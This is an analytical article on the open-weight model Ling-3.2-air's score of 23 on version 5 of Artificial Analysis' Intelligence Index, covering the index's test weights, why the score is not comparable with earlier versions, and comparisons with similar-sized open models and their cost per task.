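In this test, the model receives a PDF and answers in text, so TechNode is wrong to describe the result as a gain in "generating PDF documents". Epoch AI's *GDP.pdf* describes the task as finding and interpreting information in documents, and IT之家 counts the result as an improvement in reasoning about professional documents. AA-Briefcase is the relevant test of whether Ling-3.2-air can produce a good report or presentation.

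The score may also be a poor measure of how well the model reads images. Artificial Analysis prepares the files with optical character recognition, which converts pictures of text into text, so the model may not have to read every page as an image. A company that plans to give it raw scans should test how well it reads them separately.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Version 5 of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis launched on 27 October 2026, combines nine tests in four categories that each count for a quarter:

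| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | carries out long office assignments | 15% | yes |
| | AutomationBench-AA | runs workflows across business applications | 5% | yes |
| | GDP.pdf | answers questions about long PDFs | 5% | no |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | makes 132 changes to open-source software | 15% | yes |
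| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | completes tasks in a terminal | 10% | no |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | carries out 70 research workflows | 15% | no |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | solves 40 research-level physics problems | 10% | yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | answers 3,000 factual questions | 15% | yes |
| | HLE-Diamond | answers 1,000 difficult academic questions | 10% | no |

Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the total, up from 40% in September's version 4.2 and 20% in version 4.1.

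Ling-3.2-air scores 23 on version 5.0.1. Three of its published results account for about 6.6 of those points. AutomationBench-AA contributes 61 × 0.05 = 3.05, GDP.pdf 16 × 0.05 = 0.8 and Terminal-Bench 27 × 0.10 = 2.7. The other six tests have 80% of the weight and contribute the remaining 16.4 points, so the model averages about 21 on them. Ant's emphasis on AutomationBench-AA therefore gives a flattering impression of the model's general ability, since 61% is far above its average and the test has only 5% of the weight.

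The science tests probably hold Ling-3.2-air back. Artificial Analysis found that most open-weight models scored below 10% on Terminal-Bench-Science, and the best one with released weights scored 13%. FrontierCode is also difficult because an attempt scores zero if it fails any check that a project's maintainer would require before accepting the change. Claude Opus 5.5 led in October with 46%.

AA-Omniscience also measures invention, but it tests recall from training rather than the use of supplied files, as the legal test does. The share of correct answers makes up two-thirds of the score, and the rest depends on how often a model declines to answer a question instead of getting it wrong. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small has a hallucination rate of 27% on this test, down from 61% for its predecessor, mainly because it attempts fewer questions. Its accuracy is only two points higher. Neither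 IT之家 nor Local Model Watch reports a result for Ling-3.2-air.

When version 5 came out, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 and GLM-5.3 were the best models with released weights, at 32. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place the next day, and by mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, so the highest score is probably above 58 now. Among open models, Inkling 2 Small scored 31 in early November, close to the October leaders, but Thinking Machines had promised but not yet released its weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were also unreleased in October, scored 46, twice Ling-3.2-air's score.

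### Why 23 is not a fall from 42

Ling-3.2-air's score of 23 is not directly comparable with the 42 that Ling-3.0-flash-VL scored on version 4.1.1 of the Index, because the Index's tests have since changed. In September, Artificial Analysis added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and removed GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that had become too easy. Version 5 added the research and software tests, replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, and dropped three other tests.

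Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59 at the beginning of September but 31 on version 5.0.1, which shows how much the change matters. No simple conversion works for other models. The September Ling model's 42 would become 14 if it fell by the same 28 points, but 22 if it fell in the same proportion.

The individual tests provide a better comparison. Ling-3.2-air's gains on AutomationBench-AA, GDP.pdf and Terminal-Bench are worth

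45.3 × 0.05 + 7.6 × 0.05 + 27 × 0.10 ≈ 5.3 points

on version 5. If the September model had equalled it on the other six tests, it would have scored about 18. It was well behind on AA-Briefcase, which has three times the weight of AutomationBench-AA, so its score would probably have been lower still. Ling-3.2-air is clearly the stronger of the two models, by perhaps five to ten points on the current scale.

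### Open models of similar size

For someone choosing a model to download, the leader's score matters less than what else would run on the same hardware. These models have scores on version 5:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 594B | 17B | 31 |
| Ling-3.2-air | 124B | 5.5B | 23 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33B | probably 33B | 20 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27B | probably 27B | 20 |

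The last two models have only one parameter count in their names, which suggests that they are dense. Ling-3.2-air scores three points higher and does about a fifth or a sixth as much computation per token, but it needs around four times as much memory. It is the better choice for a server that has plenty of memory and must answer quickly, while the smaller models suit a computer with a single graphics card.

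A lead of three points is small but unlikely to be pure chance, because errors on the separate tests partly cancel out. The standard error of three to six points on Terminal-Bench changes the Index by at most 0.6 points. Scores on the tests a user cares about may matter more than the total. For example, Nanbeige4.3-33B and Qwen3.8 27B have equal totals, but Artificial Analysis describes Nanbeige4.3-33B as stronger in terminal work and weaker in knowledge.

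Inkling 2 Mini, which Thinking Machines released in November with open weights, also scores 20. It is a looped transformer, which passes each token through the same layers several times to get more computation out of fewer parameters. At its release, no model that Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured scored higher with as few active parameters. Ling-3.2-air came out a few days later and may have changed that.

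Cost per task can be used to compare models that use different numbers of tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced it as the total cost of running the Index divided by the number of tasks, and now reports a weighted average. Inkling 2 Small costs $1.18 per task. About $0.15 of that pays for the 150,000 tokens it writes, and most of the rest pays for input, much of which is history that is sent again.

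The published reports don't include Artificial Analysis' figure for Ling-3.2-air. At the September model's prices, Ling-3.2-air would cost about $0.26 to $0.60 per task if it used as many tokens as Inkling 2 Small. The range is wide because Ant's discount relative to Inkling is larger for new text than for cached text.

Some closed models are also good value. Claude Opus 5.5 at low effort scores 35 for $0.98 per task, and GPT-6.1 Sol at maximum effort scores 55 for $1.27. A company that can send its data to another firm's servers could get more than twice Ling-3.2-air's score for perhaps two to five times the price.
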